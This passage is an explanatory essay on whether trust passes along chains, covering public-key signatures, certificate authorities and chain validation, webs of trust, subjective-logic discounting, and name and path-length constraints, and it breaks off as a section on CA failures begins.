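# Is trust transitive? Certificate chains, webs of trust, delegated credentials and chains of AI advisors

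## Keys, signatures and the problem of the stranger

A relation is transitive if it passes along a chain. If Alice is older than Bob and Bob is older than Carol, for example, then Alice is older than Carol. Whether trust works this way matters in computer security because computers routinely deal with websites, people and devices their owners have never met, usually relying on a third party to vouch for them. Web browsers, encrypted e-mail programs, login systems and security chips each pass trust along in their own way. The same question arises for a chain of AI advisors, in which each AI system vets the next or advises people about it.

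Most of the older systems build on public-key cryptography, a set of methods from the 1970s that let strangers exchange secrets and sign documents over an open network. These methods don't establish who a key belongs to, and the rest of the subject developed to address that gap.

### Public and private keys

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret first had to share a key, a secret number used to scramble and unscramble their messages. Someone had to carry that key from one to the other. Diffie and Hellman argued in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) that business contacts between strangers could not wait for a courier or registered mail. The number of keys was also a problem. A network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a thousand people who all want private conversations with one another need 499,500 keys.

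Diffie and Hellman proposed splitting the key in two. Carol's computer generates a matching public key and private key. She publishes the public key, and anyone can use it to scramble a message to her. Only the private key unscrambles the message, and she never sends that key anywhere. The scheme works only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one in a realistic amount of time. A thousand users now need a thousand key pairs, and they no longer need couriers to deliver secret keys.

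The split also makes signatures possible. Diffie later wrote in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that one person can encrypt a message so that many people can read it. If Carol transforms a message with her private key, anyone can reverse the transformation with her public key, and nobody without the private key could have produced the result.

Diffie and Hellman had the idea in 1976 but no fully practical way to carry it out. The mathematicians Rivest, Shamir and Adleman soon published one, now known as RSA, and Kohnfelder (1978), in *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem*, a bachelor's thesis at MIT, set out how to build a working system from it. The arithmetic fits on a napkin if the numbers are small:

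- Carol picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33. She also works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
- She picks two exponents, e = 3 and d = 7, whose product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when she divides it by 20. Her public key is the pair (33, 3). Her private key is 7.
- To sign the message "4", she raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. That remainder, 16, is her signature.
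- To check it, Alice raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. She gets 4, the original message.

If someone changes the message to "5" in transit, Alice's calculation still gives 4, and she sees the mismatch. To forge a signature on "5", the forger needs Carol's private exponent, and the known way to find it is to factor 33 into 3 and 11. That is trivial for 33, but Kohnfelder's proposed system used values of n about 400 decimal digits long. According to a table in his thesis, factoring such a number would take roughly 10³⁴ operations with the best method of the day. He had no proof that a faster method could not exist, but many mathematicians had looked for one and failed.

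Documents are too long to sign as a single number, so signing software first runs the document through a hash function, which reduces text of any length to a short fingerprint. In the routine described in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), the signer transforms the fingerprint with the private key, and the recipient recomputes the fingerprint from the document and compares the two. If anyone has changed even a comma, the fingerprints differ.

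### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who held the private key matching a given public key signed exactly these bytes. That proof is useful, but it establishes less than people tend to assume.

A valid signature does not prove that the message is true, since Carol can sign a false invoice. Nor does it prove that she is honest or competent, or that she read what she signed. A thief with her private key can sign just as well as she can, and Kohnfelder thought that stealing the key was probably the easiest way into any high-security system. An eavesdropper can also record a signed order and send it again next week, which is why Kohnfelder wanted every message to include the time or a sequence number.

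The mathematics links a signature to a key, but nothing in the pair (33, 3) connects it to a person named Carol, so somebody has to link the key to her name.

### The interception attack

Suppose Alice wants to write to Carol, whom she has never met. She could simply ask Carol for her public key, which is not a secret. But an attacker, traditionally called Mallory, controls a machine on the route between them, perhaps the wireless router in a café.

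1. Alice sends Carol a message asking for her public key.
2. Carol replies with her real key. Mallory catches the reply, keeps Carol's key for himself and sends Alice his own public key under Carol's name.
3. Alice scrambles her letter with the key she received and sends it off.
4. Mallory unscrambles the letter with his private key and reads it. He changes it if he wants to, scrambles it again with Carol's real key and passes it on.
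5. Carol opens what looks like an ordinary letter. When she asks for Alice's key in order to reply, Mallory makes the same swap in the other direction.

From then on Mallory reads and edits everything and can sign in either name, without breaking any cipher. Every check Alice's software runs succeeds, because the signatures on "Carol's" letters match the key Alice has on file for Carol, and Mallory supplied both. If Alice grows suspicious and writes to ask whether the key is really Carol's, Mallory answers that letter too. In Kohnfelder's words, "the enemy's key is as genuine as any other" unless Alice has some further information.

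Public-key cryptography still needs a protected channel, but the channel that carries the keys no longer has to be secret, as it did under older methods. An enemy may read every key, so long as he cannot replace one without somebody noticing. This is much easier to arrange, since a published list will do, but someone still has to arrange it. Kohnfelder concluded that two strangers cannot begin communicating securely without a trusted third party or a line that reliably identifies the sender.

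### Certificates

Diffie and Hellman had suggested a public directory of keys, and they stressed that its keepers must guard it against unauthorised changes. Kohnfelder, who called the directory the Public File, described how it would work. Each user visits once in person, registers a name and a public key, and takes home the directory's own public key. When Alice later wants to write to Carol, she asks the directory for Carol's key and receives a signed answer that Mallory cannot forge.

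Kohnfelder disliked this arrangement. Every first contact between two people had to pause while each consulted the directory. A directory in constant use would grow large, expensive and hard to update securely. Anyone who subverted it could impersonate every user. He also asked who could reliably run such a directory for all the world's diplomatic traffic.

His remedy for the first two complaints was the certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. The authority signs it once, in advance, and Carol keeps it and shows it to whoever asks. Kohnfelder's version had three parts: the name, the key, and an "authenticator" that ties them together. To make the authenticator, the authority encrypts Carol's name with Carol's public key and then applies its own private key to the result. To check it, Alice applies the authority's public key to the authenticator, encrypts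 the name with the key in the certificate, and sees whether the two results match.

Present-day certificates are simpler to describe because the authority signs the whole document. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) is the internet's technical standard for certificates. The contents it lists include the names of the subject and issuer, the public key, a serial number and the dates between which the certificate is valid.

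The certificate makes Mallory's attack harder. If he forwards Carol's real certificate, Alice scrambles her letter with Carol's real key and he cannot read it. If he replaces the key inside the certificate with his own, the authority's signature no longer matches. He can apply for his own certificate, but it will carry his name, and Alice is looking for Carol's. It does not matter how the certificate reaches Alice, because the signature protects it. Cooper and colleagues point out that certificates can travel through untrusted servers, and even Mallory could safely deliver Carol's.

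An attacker can still target the authority. A certificate authority, or CA, is an organisation whose signature on certificates other people accept, so the reliability of those certificates depends on how carefully it checks before it signs. The standard allows a CA either to ask for technical proof that the applicant holds the private key or to accept the applicant's word. Browser makers demand more. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires CAs to confirm whatever an applicant supplies through an independent source or a separate channel, and to make sure that an applicant for a website certificate is authorised to use every domain name in it. These checks don't cover the applicant's character, so a swindler who registers a domain name can get a valid certificate for it.

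Kohnfelder acknowledged that certificates made the authority more convenient but no safer. An enemy who takes control of it can issue bogus certificates, just as he could have made the old directory send out false answers.

### Chains and root stores

Alice can check the signature on Carol's certificate only if she already has the CA's public key. If that key also reaches her over the network, she has the same problem she had with Mallory in the café. One solution is a certificate chain, in which a second certificate from another CA vouches for the first CA's key, and perhaps a third vouches for the second's. Cooper and colleagues explain that chains are needed because a user's software starts with only a limited number of CA keys it can be sure of, and a chain connects those keys to everyone else.

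A typical chain on the web has three certificates. Carol's website presents her own certificate, signed by a company we'll call Intermediate Ltd, and Intermediate Ltd's certificate, signed by Root Ltd. Alice's browser already holds Root Ltd's key, which it uses to check Intermediate Ltd's certificate. It then uses the key in that certificate to check Carol's. Intermediate Ltd is an intermediate CA, meaning a CA whose key a root or another intermediate vouches for. Alice is the relying party, a term for anyone who acts on a certificate, a credential or a report.

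The chain has to stop somewhere. Root Ltd usually signs its own certificate, which proves very little, since Mallory could make a self-signed certificate in Root Ltd's name in a few seconds. The certificate only packages a key. Checking has to start from a key that the user accepts because it arrived by some other, reliable route, which Shirey's glossary calls a "trust anchor".

For most people that route is a software download. A root store is the list of CA keys that a browser or operating system accepts without further proof. Mozilla ships one with Firefox and the e-mail program Thunderbird, and marks each entry with the purposes it may serve, such as websites or e-mail. According to Mozilla's policy, the software can then anchor a chain "without having to ask users for further permission or information." Mozilla decides which CAs get in, and requires audits before admission and at least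 once a year afterwards. The audits cover the roots and every intermediate technically able to issue working website or e-mail certificates. Users may add or remove entries, but few people could name an organisation on the list.

The list of trusted roots can be short. Cooper and colleagues describe a 1993 design for secure e-mail that had a single root for the entire internet, with policy authorities beneath it and ordinary CAs beneath those. The later standard dropped that rigid hierarchy and allows a chain to begin with whatever CA the user's organisation prefers.

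### Other ways to meet a stranger

People who can meet face to face can simply swap keys. Kohnfelder imagined users handing one another magnetic cards with their keys on them, which would have protected them even against an enemy inside the computer network. For everyone else, engineers have come up with several ways of deciding whether a stranger's key is the right one:

- Alice's software can accept the word of a fixed list of authorities, as a browser does with its root store.
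- Alice can rely on signatures from people she knows, as users of the e-mail encryption program PGP do when they judge for themselves whom to believe about other people's keys.
- An algorithm can compute a score for the stranger from the pattern of who vouches for whom.
- Her software can remember the key it saw at the first meeting and warn her if a different one turns up later.
- She can insist on signatures from several independent parties before she accepts anything.
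- She can ask for a report, signed by a chip inside the stranger's machine, on the software that the machine has loaded.

In the first two, and in most versions of the others, Alice acts on what somebody or something else reports. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, describes where this leads: if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it, and the whole arrangement is as secure as its weakest link. In Microsoft's *Glossary*, by contrast, each user decides whether to trust another party for a specific purpose and whether that trust should be transitive, though someone who opens a web page has rarely made any such decision.

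Shirey discourages the phrase "trust chain" because a user can verify every signature in a chain and still have good reason to distrust one of the CAs that made them. Verifying the signatures establishes only which keys signed which statements. If Alice accepts Bob's word about Carol on that basis, she still doesn't know how well Bob checked, whether he has kept his private key secret, or whether he would vouch for someone he should not.

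## When trust passes from one party to the next, and when it does not

"Older than" is transitive because it depends only on people's ages, not on anyone's decision. If trust were transitive too, Alice would trust Carol whenever she trusted Bob and Bob trusted Carol, even if she had never heard of Carol. Computer scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether trust is transitive. They disagree partly about what "trust" means and partly about how much Alice can learn from Bob's opinion.

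### Trust that Alice never agreed to

Every secure system rests on assumptions about who will behave properly. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, a paper from a 1996 workshop on security protocols, Christianson and Harbison (1997) objected that if trust passed along automatically, Bob could add to Alice's assumptions without her consent and sometimes without her knowledge. They valued public-key cryptography for its potential to keep trust local, so that nobody has to depend on people they haven't chosen, and automatic transitivity would undo that.

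Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, later restated the argument with an attacker, Rob, who wants to take money from Alice's bank account. Alice needs to be sure that nobody can derive "Alice trusts Rob" from her assumptions. If trust is automatically transitive, that statement follows as soon as Bob, whom Alice trusts, decides to trust Rob. Bob may also keep quiet about whom he trusts, for privacy or business reasons, so Alice may find out too late. Christianson called this the "promiscuous transitivity" of trust.

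He found the same problem in certificate authorities (CAs) arranged as a tree. Suppose A is the top CA, with B and C beneath it. Edwina is a client of B, and George is a client of C.

1. Edwina wants George's public key and trusts B to provide it.
2. B doesn't know George's key, but trusts A to provide it.
3. A doesn't know it either. C does, so Edwina has to assume that A trusts C.

For every client to reach every other client by passing trust up one branch and down another, all the CAs must trust one another, and each client must trust the entire tree. A mistake at C can hurt Edwina even though she has no dealings with C. A browser starts from a root rather than a local CA, but its user is in a similar position, because the chain to an unfamiliar website may run through any intermediate that an accepted root has certified. Herald, Clarke and Christianson noted in *A non-transitive trust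 model for key distribution* that PGP users make the same hidden assumption.

### Relying on people without trusting them

Edwina does depend on C, whatever she thinks of it. In his doctoral thesis, *Trusting in Computer Systems*, Harbison (1997) called this kind of dependence reliance rather than trust. Alice relies on Bob if she needs him to get something done. If Bob needs Carol for the same job, Alice relies on Carol too, whether or not she agrees to it or knows about it. Reliance is therefore transitive, and Harbison suspected that people who called trust transitive were usually thinking of reliance. He gave the example of Cheswick and Bellovin, whose 1994 book on firewalls used "transitive trust" to describe a computer accepting a second machine without knowing that the second has accepted a third.

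The distinction between trust and reliance matters most when Alice can check the work. In one of Christianson's examples, Alice has written some software and needs a certificate that it complies with ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard. Bob has the authority to issue the certificate, and Carol runs the tests for him. Alice relies on both. But the tests are public, so if she has the skill, she can run them herself and check whether Bob did his job, even if she never learns that Carol exists. For Christianson, trust is a substitute for knowledge and always carries some risk, so Alice needs less of it wherever she can check. She may also trust Bob with a job she could do herself, in which case she trusts him without relying on him.

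Trust does not become verification as it spreads. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (Pezlar, 2026) proposes a logic for trust in computer programs in which a user who trusts one program can come to trust others built on it. The logic has no rule for inferring "I have verified that this works" from "I trust that this works," so some of the programs the user trusts may still fail.

### How honest people can pass on bad advice

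The chain can fail even when Bob is careful and honest. Christianson imagined that Bob has his car serviced by Carol, who does excellent work. Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, and he sends her to Carol. He doesn't know that Carol fancies him and has been giving his car special attention. Bob was right to trust Carol and he told Alice the truth, but Alice still gets worse service. Bob knew from experience only how Carol treats him, which is weaker evidence of how she treats anyone else.

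Christianson also tried to prove that trust is transitive, to see where the proof would fail. He started by defining trust. Alice trusts Bob about something if she would believe it on hearing that he had said it. He then split this trust into two parts. Alice trusts Bob's honesty if she assumes that he believes what he says, and she trusts his competence if she adopts whatever she thinks he believes. She can trust one without the other. Harbison described a finance officer whose honesty nobody doubted but who had a drinking problem, so the figures his department produced after a long lunch tended to need correcting.

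The attempted proof goes as follows:

1. Alice hears Carol make a statement.
2. Bob trusts Carol, so he would believe the statement if he knew what Alice knows.
3. Alice trusts Bob's competence, so she believes what he would believe.
4. Alice therefore believes Carol's statement, which amounts to trusting Carol.

The proof doesn't depend on Bob's honesty, so it would work equally well if he were a liar. That made Christianson suspicious, and he traced the error to step 2, where Carol's words can mean one thing to Alice and another to Bob.

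In his counterexample, Carol holds the backup key to Bob's files in the cloud and is about to lose power for good while Bob is offline. She can broadcast the key, so that Bob can still reach his files, or destroy it, so that nobody else can. Bob has told her which to do, but Alice doesn't know what he chose. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice now falsely believes that the string is the key, although Bob has said nothing to her and has not betrayed her trust. Bob can trust Carol completely even if what she tells other people is false.

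### The case for letting trust pass

In the security blog post *Misunderstanding Trust*, Wall (2012) disputed the claim by Peter Biddle, a Microsoft developer, that trust isn't transitive. Wall thought Biddle's examples changed the subject halfway through, for instance from flying planes to handling firearms. He argued that trust does pass when it concerns the same thing throughout the chain. Suppose passengers trust a pilot to fly the plane, and the pilot hands the controls to a chimpanzee he trusts while he naps. Wall concluded that the passengers are trusting the chimpanzee, absurd as it sounds, because their lives depend on it. Most people are much more comfortable with the same conclusion when an autopilot replaces the chimpanzee.

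In Harbison's terms, the passengers rely on the chimpanzee, and Wall himself ended by recommending "relies on" for many such cases. He also gave an example against strict transitivity. You trust a surgeon who has done 300 operations, and she trusts a colleague who has done six, but you may not want the colleague operating on your brain. Wall answered that trust comes in degrees, which he proposed to model as a number between 0 and 1. That is sensible, but it gives up the original claim, because if you can accept a surgeon and refuse the colleague she trusts, then trust in the ordinary yes-or-no sense isn't transitive.

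Jøsang and Pope (2005), in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, set out requirements that a chain must meet before trust can pass along it. Jøsang, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, a 2007 book chapter, explained the idea with car mechanics:

- **The purpose must stay the same.** Alice may rate Bob highly as a babysitter while Bob rates Eric highly as a mechanic, but nothing follows about whether she should trust Eric with either job.
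- **Every link but the last must be referral trust.** This is trust that someone can judge who else will do a thing well. The last link must be functional trust, meaning trust that someone will do the thing well. Alice needs to think Bob a good judge of mechanics, and Bob needs to think Eric a good mechanic.
- **Bob must actually recommend Eric.** Trust that he keeps to himself doesn't reach Alice.

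The chain can be longer. If Bob knows no mechanics but believes his friend Claire does, he can pass on her recommendation, and Alice then depends on Bob's judgment of Claire as well as Claire's judgment of mechanics. PGP similarly separates whether a key is genuine from whether to accept its owner's word about other keys.

These conditions resolve much of Christianson and Harbison's objection. Alice picked Bob as an adviser, he told her whom he recommends, and she can turn the advice down. If Bob privately decides to trust Rob, her assumptions don't change. The conditions don't resolve the garage example, which the section on arithmetic below returns to.

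The philosopher Alfano defended a similar position for people in *The Topology of Communities of Trust*. In his account, to trust someone is to count on their competence, goodwill and good sense in some area of life. If Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol in the same area, Alice has a reason to trust Carol, though other reasons may outweigh it. People who are good at something tend to be better than average at recognising others who are good at it, so Bob's trust is evidence of Carol's competence. And if Bob has goodwill towards Alice and good sense, he is unlikely to direct her to someone he expects to betray her.

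Alfano also described vicarious trust, in which Alice trusts Carol through Bob. It requires Alice to trust Bob's judgment about who is trustworthy, which is close to Jøsang's referral trust. The test is whether Alice would go on trusting Carol if she got to know her directly. When the test fails, Alice may start to doubt Bob as well. If you tell a friend your secrets and discover that he repeats everything to a sibling you distrust, you will probably stop telling him. Bob can strengthen Alice's reason to trust Carol by vouching for her, which for Alfano means making himself accountable if Carol lets Alice down.

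The garage example weakens one step of this argument. Alfano reasoned that Carol would probably act in keeping with Bob's goodwill towards Alice, but Carol's goodwill was towards Bob in particular. Alice still had some reason to try the garage, but it turned out to be a poor one. Alfano's conclusion holds, because he claimed only that such a reason exists and may be outweighed. However, Alice cannot tell from it how strong the reason is.

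### Putting numbers on a chain

Jøsang's subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions, gives an answer in numbers. An opinion about someone has three parts that add up to 1: belief (b) that they will do the job, disbelief (d), and uncertainty (u), which covers whatever the evidence leaves open. Suppose Alice's opinion of Bob as a recommender is (b₁, d₁, u₁), and Bob's opinion of Carol as a mechanic is (b₂, d₂, u₂). The discounting rule gives Alice an opinion of Carol:

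- belief = b₁ × b₂
- disbelief = b₁ × d₂
- uncertainty = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂

Alice adopts Bob's view of Carol only as far as she trusts his judgment. Any doubt or disbelief she has about his judgment becomes uncertainty about Carol. If she thinks Bob is a hopeless judge of mechanics, she learns nothing about Carol from his praise or his criticism.

Take two links, each with belief 0.9, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.1. Alice's belief in Carol is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Her uncertainty is 0 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. For longer chains, she applies the rule again at each link:

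| Links | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

As a chain of favourable reports gets longer, Alice knows less about the person at the end, but she doesn't come to think badly of them, because her disbelief stays at zero. If she requires a belief of at least 0.8 before she acts, she will accept a stranger two links away but refuse one three links away, even though every person in the chain strongly trusts the next.

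The right cut-off depends on the situation. Jøsang separated reliability trust, an estimate of how likely someone or something is to perform, from decision trust, a willingness to depend on them in a given situation. His example was an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. Someone who refuses to climb down it in a fire drill may reasonably use it in a real fire, because the rope is no less reliable than before and staying in the building is more dangerous. A belief of 0.59 might be enough for Alice when she is choosing a garage but far too little when she is choosing a brain surgeon.

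### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Multiplying the beliefs makes sense if the links are independent. If each link has a 0.9 chance of being sound, five independent links are all sound 59% of the time. If the links always fail together, perhaps because everyone in the chain relied on the same misleading review, the whole chain is sound 90% of the time. If no two links ever fail at the same moment, the figure drops to 50%. So Alice's number could be a good deal too high or too low, but the true figure lies between 50% and 90%.

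The danger is greater when Alice combines several recommendations. Suppose Bob and Dave each recommend Carol, and either recommendation alone would give Alice belief 0.81 and uncertainty 0.19. Subjective logic's rule for merging independent opinions raises her belief to about 0.90 and cuts her uncertainty to about 0.10. But if Bob and Dave are both repeating what Claire told them, Alice has heard one opinion twice and should be no more confident than if she had heard it once. To prevent this double counting, Jøsang required people to base referrals on first-hand experience, or to remove second-hand information before passing an opinion on. Some algorithms that score everyone in a large network relax this rule and limit the weight of each referral instead.

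The discounting rule also makes too little allowance for recommenders who lie. *A Formal Analysis of Trust Operations* (Muller, 2013) uses probability theory to derive formulas for combining trust, allowing for recommenders who lie in different ways. It compares them with published formulas that make similar assumptions, and finds that some common features are right and others are consistently wrong.

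Lies are hard for the discounting rule to handle. Suppose only 10 garages in 100 are good. Bob is honest and well informed nine times out of ten, and otherwise praises whatever garage Alice asks about, perhaps for a fee. If Alice asked about all 100, he would praise the 10 good ones and, on average, 9 of the 90 bad ones, so his praise would be right about 53% of the time. Yet if Bob says he is certain, the rule gives Alice a belief of 0.9. It holds her opinion of Bob fixed, although his praise is a reason to suspect him when most garages are bad. The rule also fails to use a consistent liar, who could be informative. If Bob always reported the opposite of a coin toss, and Alice knew it, she would learn the result every time, but the rule would class him as a source she disbelieves and leave her completely uncertain.

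Jøsang's requirement of a single purpose is hard to apply. In Christianson's garage example, Alice and Bob both want a good mechanic, so their purposes seem to match, but Bob's recommendation of Carol misleads Alice. Alice could define the purpose more narrowly as "servicing Alice's car," which would rule out the recommendation because Bob has no experience of how Carol services Alice's car. But hardly anyone else does either, so almost no recommendation would count. In practice Alice has to judge whether Carol has any reason to treat her differently from Bob, which the formula doesn't determine.

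### What survives on each side

Christianson and Harbison's objection still applies to any arrangement that treats Bob's choices as Alice's without telling her. A reader of Wall's post made a related point by quoting US government guidelines on public cloud computing, which warn that trust is "often not transitive" and call for providers to disclose their subcontractors before the customer signs. Disclosure lets Alice refuse, though she still has to judge how well the provider chooses subcontractors.

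Defenders of transitivity can still make a more modest claim. Bob's recommendation gives Alice some reason to trust Carol if he is a good judge of the job in question, if he reports honestly from his own experience, and if Carol will treat Alice much as she treated him. That reason weakens with every link, even though Alice depends fully on everyone in the chain. By Jøsang's rule, her belief that the fifth person in a five-link chain will do the job is 0.59.

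## How a certificate chain is checked, and how authority within it is limited

In Jøsang's arithmetic, trust weakens as a chain gets longer. A web browser instead makes a yes-or-no decision, and it treats a website at the end of a long chain the same as one at the end of a short chain. It follows the procedure in RFC 5280, the certificate standard by Cooper and colleagues. The standard also lets a CA limit what the CAs below it can do, but on the public web, CAs almost never limit which websites another CA may vouch for.

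### Checking each certificate in turn

Alice's browser starts from a root key it already accepts and works along the chain towards Carol's website. It skips the root's own certificate. For every other certificate, the browser confirms that:

- the signature matches the issuer's key
- the current date falls between the certificate's start and end dates
- the issuer has not revoked the certificate, meaning withdrawn it early
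- the issuer's name matches the name of the CA in the preceding certificate
- the names in the certificate respect any limits from earlier in the chain
- the browser understands every extension, or optional field, that the issuer marked as critical.

All the certificates except the last belong to CAs. For those, the browser also confirms that:

- a field called "basic constraints" contains a flag saying that the holder is a CA
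- the chain has not used up the number of intermediates it may contain
- signing certificates is among the permitted uses of the key, if the certificate lists any.

If any check fails, the browser rejects the whole chain. The procedure also tracks certificate policies, which are codes for the rules a CA followed, but parts of this tracking are optional.

The CA flag matters because Carol has a valid certificate and her own private key, which she could use to sign a certificate for Alice's bank. Every signature in the resulting chain would be valid, and the browser would reject the chain only because Carol's certificate lacks the flag. In 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that Internet Explorer didn't check the flag, so anyone with an ordinary website certificate could impersonate any other site to its users. Apple fixed the same mistake on the iPhone in 2011.

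### Limits on length, names and uses

A path-length limit is a number in a CA's certificate that sets the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may come after it in the chain. The website's certificate at the end doesn't count. A CA with a limit of 0 can therefore sign certificates for websites but cannot create another CA. A CA with a limit of 1 can create other CAs, but those cannot create any more. A certificate without this number sets no limit.

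A CA's certificate can include name constraints, which are lists of the names that later certificates in the chain may or may not contain. A name on both the permitted and excluded lists is excluded. If the permitted list contains only example.com, the CA can vouch for example.com and its subdomains, such as www.example.com, but not for example.net.

These lists apply separately to each type of name. The test files for the Go programming language include a chain that permits only domain names ending in example.com, but a certificate for the IP address 10.1.1.1 still passes. A CA that wants to confine an intermediate to one company's websites has to restrict IP addresses as well.

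Extended key usage is a list of purposes for a key, such as identifying websites, signing software or protecting e-mail. Cooper and colleagues expected it to appear mainly in the last certificate of a chain, but browser makers also use it to limit intermediates. Under Mozilla's policy, an intermediate whose list includes neither website identification, e-mail protection nor the catch-all "any purpose" cannot issue working website or e-mail certificates, and Mozilla's audit rules don't apply to it.

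As the browser moves along the chain, it combines the limits set by each certificate. If one CA has permission for example.com and gives the next CA permission for shop.example.com, the next CA can vouch only for names under shop.example.com. If it instead grants example.net, which it has no permission for, the two permissions don't overlap and the next CA cannot vouch for any domain name. A name excluded by one certificate stays excluded further down the chain, and the number of intermediates still allowed never rises. The rule that whoever passes on authority can narrow it but not widen it is called attenuation, and some login tokens follow it too.

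### One chain that passes and two that fail

Suppose Root Ltd signs a certificate for Intermediate Ltd with a path-length limit of 0 and example.com as the only permitted name. Intermediate Ltd then signs a certificate for www.example.com. Alice's browser has two certificates to check, so it starts a counter at 2.

1. The browser checks Intermediate Ltd's certificate with Root Ltd's key. The signature, dates and other details are fine, and the CA flag is present. The counter is above zero, so the browser may continue. It lowers the counter to 1 and then to 0, because that is the limit in the certificate. It also notes that only names under example.com are now acceptable.
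2. It checks the website's certificate with Intermediate Ltd's key. The signature is good and www.example.com is an acceptable name. The counter doesn't matter for the last certificate, so the browser accepts the chain.

Suppose Intermediate Ltd creates another CA, Branch Ltd, which signs the certificate for www.example.com. The counter starts at 3 and falls to 0 after the browser checks Intermediate Ltd's certificate. Branch Ltd's certificate has a genuine signature and a CA flag, and Carol's website has an acceptable name, but the browser rejects the chain because it can't go past another CA with the counter at 0.

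In the third case, Intermediate Ltd signs a certificate for www.example.net directly. The chain is short enough and all the signatures are valid, but the name is outside example.com, so the browser rejects it.

The browser would have accepted all three chains if Root Ltd had not set its two limits. Because of those limits, Mallory can impersonate only sites under example.com if he steals Intermediate Ltd's key.

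The length limit gives less protection than these examples suggest. To let a CA replace its own key, the standard doesn't count "self-issued" certificates, in which the issuer and the holder have the same name. The security blogger blaufish pointed out in *Path Length Constraint* (2025) that an attacker can exploit this exception. If Mallory gets into Intermediate Ltd's systems for an afternoon, he can sign a CA certificate in Intermediate Ltd's name for his own key and keep issuing certificates after he loses access. He still can't get past the name constraint, because the browser applies it to the website's certificate regardless of which certificates come in between.

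Programmers have also made mistakes in counting the certificates in a chain. In 2018 blaufish found that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, miscounted when a CA that the limit did not allow had signed a certificate in its own name. OpenSSL's developers have since fixed the fault. A change to the *crypto/x509* code in BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, corrected another mistake with self-issued intermediates. Blaufish suspected that hardly anyone was testing the limit. He also advised CAs to put limits in the first intermediate certificate, because the standard lets software ignore limits in the root certificate.

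### What happens without limits

If no certificate in a chain sets a limit, the CAs in it can vouch for any website. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024), a measurement study, treats this as one of the biggest problems in web security, because a single compromised CA endangers everyone who relies on certificates.

Even if Alice's bank buys its certificate from the most careful CA on the market, Mallory can look for the least careful CA that Alice's browser accepts and get a certificate in the bank's name there. Like Edwina in Christianson's tree of CAs, the bank depends on intermediates it has never dealt with.

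Web certificate chains are short, but there are many of them. Suppose a browser's root store leads to 100 organisations that can each vouch for any site, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that none of the 100 has one that year is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Adding another organisation raises the risk for every website, including those that never use it.

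A CA's small size does little to limit the risk it poses, as the case of Fina shows. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) reported that Fina had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses. Fina had about 201 unexpired certificates, less than 0.00002% of the total, while the non-profit behind the free CA Let's Encrypt had 46.52%. Two of the bad certificates dated from May 2025 and were still valid in September. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but Chrome's, Firefox's and Safari's did not, so the danger was mainly to users of Microsoft's Edge browser and other Windows software. The repeated errors looked more like an accident than an attack. To exploit the certificates, an attacker would also have had to divert a victim's traffic, which is easier on a public wireless network.

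A website owner can publish a record listing the CAs that may issue certificates for the site's domain name. CAs are supposed to check this record before they sign, which helps prevent mistakes by honest CAs. It doesn't stop someone who has stolen a CA's key, because they can ignore the record.

### Borrowing another CA's reach

A new CA needs years to get its root into every browser, phone and operating system, and some old devices never receive updates. Cross-signing lets it start sooner. An established CA, which most software already accepts, signs a certificate for the new CA's key. The key then has two certificates, and a browser can use whichever one leads to a root it trusts. Let's Encrypt began this way in 2015, when IdenTrust signed its intermediates so that browsers without Let's Encrypt's root would accept its certificates.

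Cross-signing benefited Let's Encrypt's users, but it also meant that Alice's browser trusted a CA she had never agreed to trust. The browser's maker accepted IdenTrust, and so accepted Let's Encrypt, which IdenTrust had chosen. Mozilla's audits reduce this problem because they also cover intermediate CAs that other organisations run.

Cross-signing also makes limits harder to enforce. Buschart (2021), in *Your opinion on misissuance under name constrained ICAs*, asked other certificate specialists about certificates that break a name constraint. One replied that nothing stops a CA from issuing a second intermediate certificate with the same name and key but without the constraint. A browser that rejects a certificate when it checks the chain through the constrained intermediate may then accept it through the unconstrained one. A limit therefore restricts a key only if every certificate for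 that key includes the limit.

Extended key usage can at least stop a cross-signature from extending trust to unrelated purposes. Since June 2025, the rules of a database that browser makers share have required cross-signed CA certificates to state that they are for websites. Let's Encrypt admitted in *Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) that it had broken this rule in September 2025, when it used its older roots to sign two new ones. It briefly stopped issuing certificates in May 2026, then revoked and replaced the cross-signatures. The websites' own certificates complied with the rules, but some needed the new intermediate to connect to the older roots.

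The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for issuing certificates, took up a similar requirement in June 2026. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Discussion Period Begins* (2026), a representative of the CA Sectigo didn't oppose the idea but was concerned that the draft wording would also block some cross-signing between document-signing roots and multipurpose roots.

### When delegated authority went wrong

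The best-known failures of intermediates involved companies and agencies that had more authority than they needed. Several appear in the *Certificate Blocklist*, a record of the certificates refused by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

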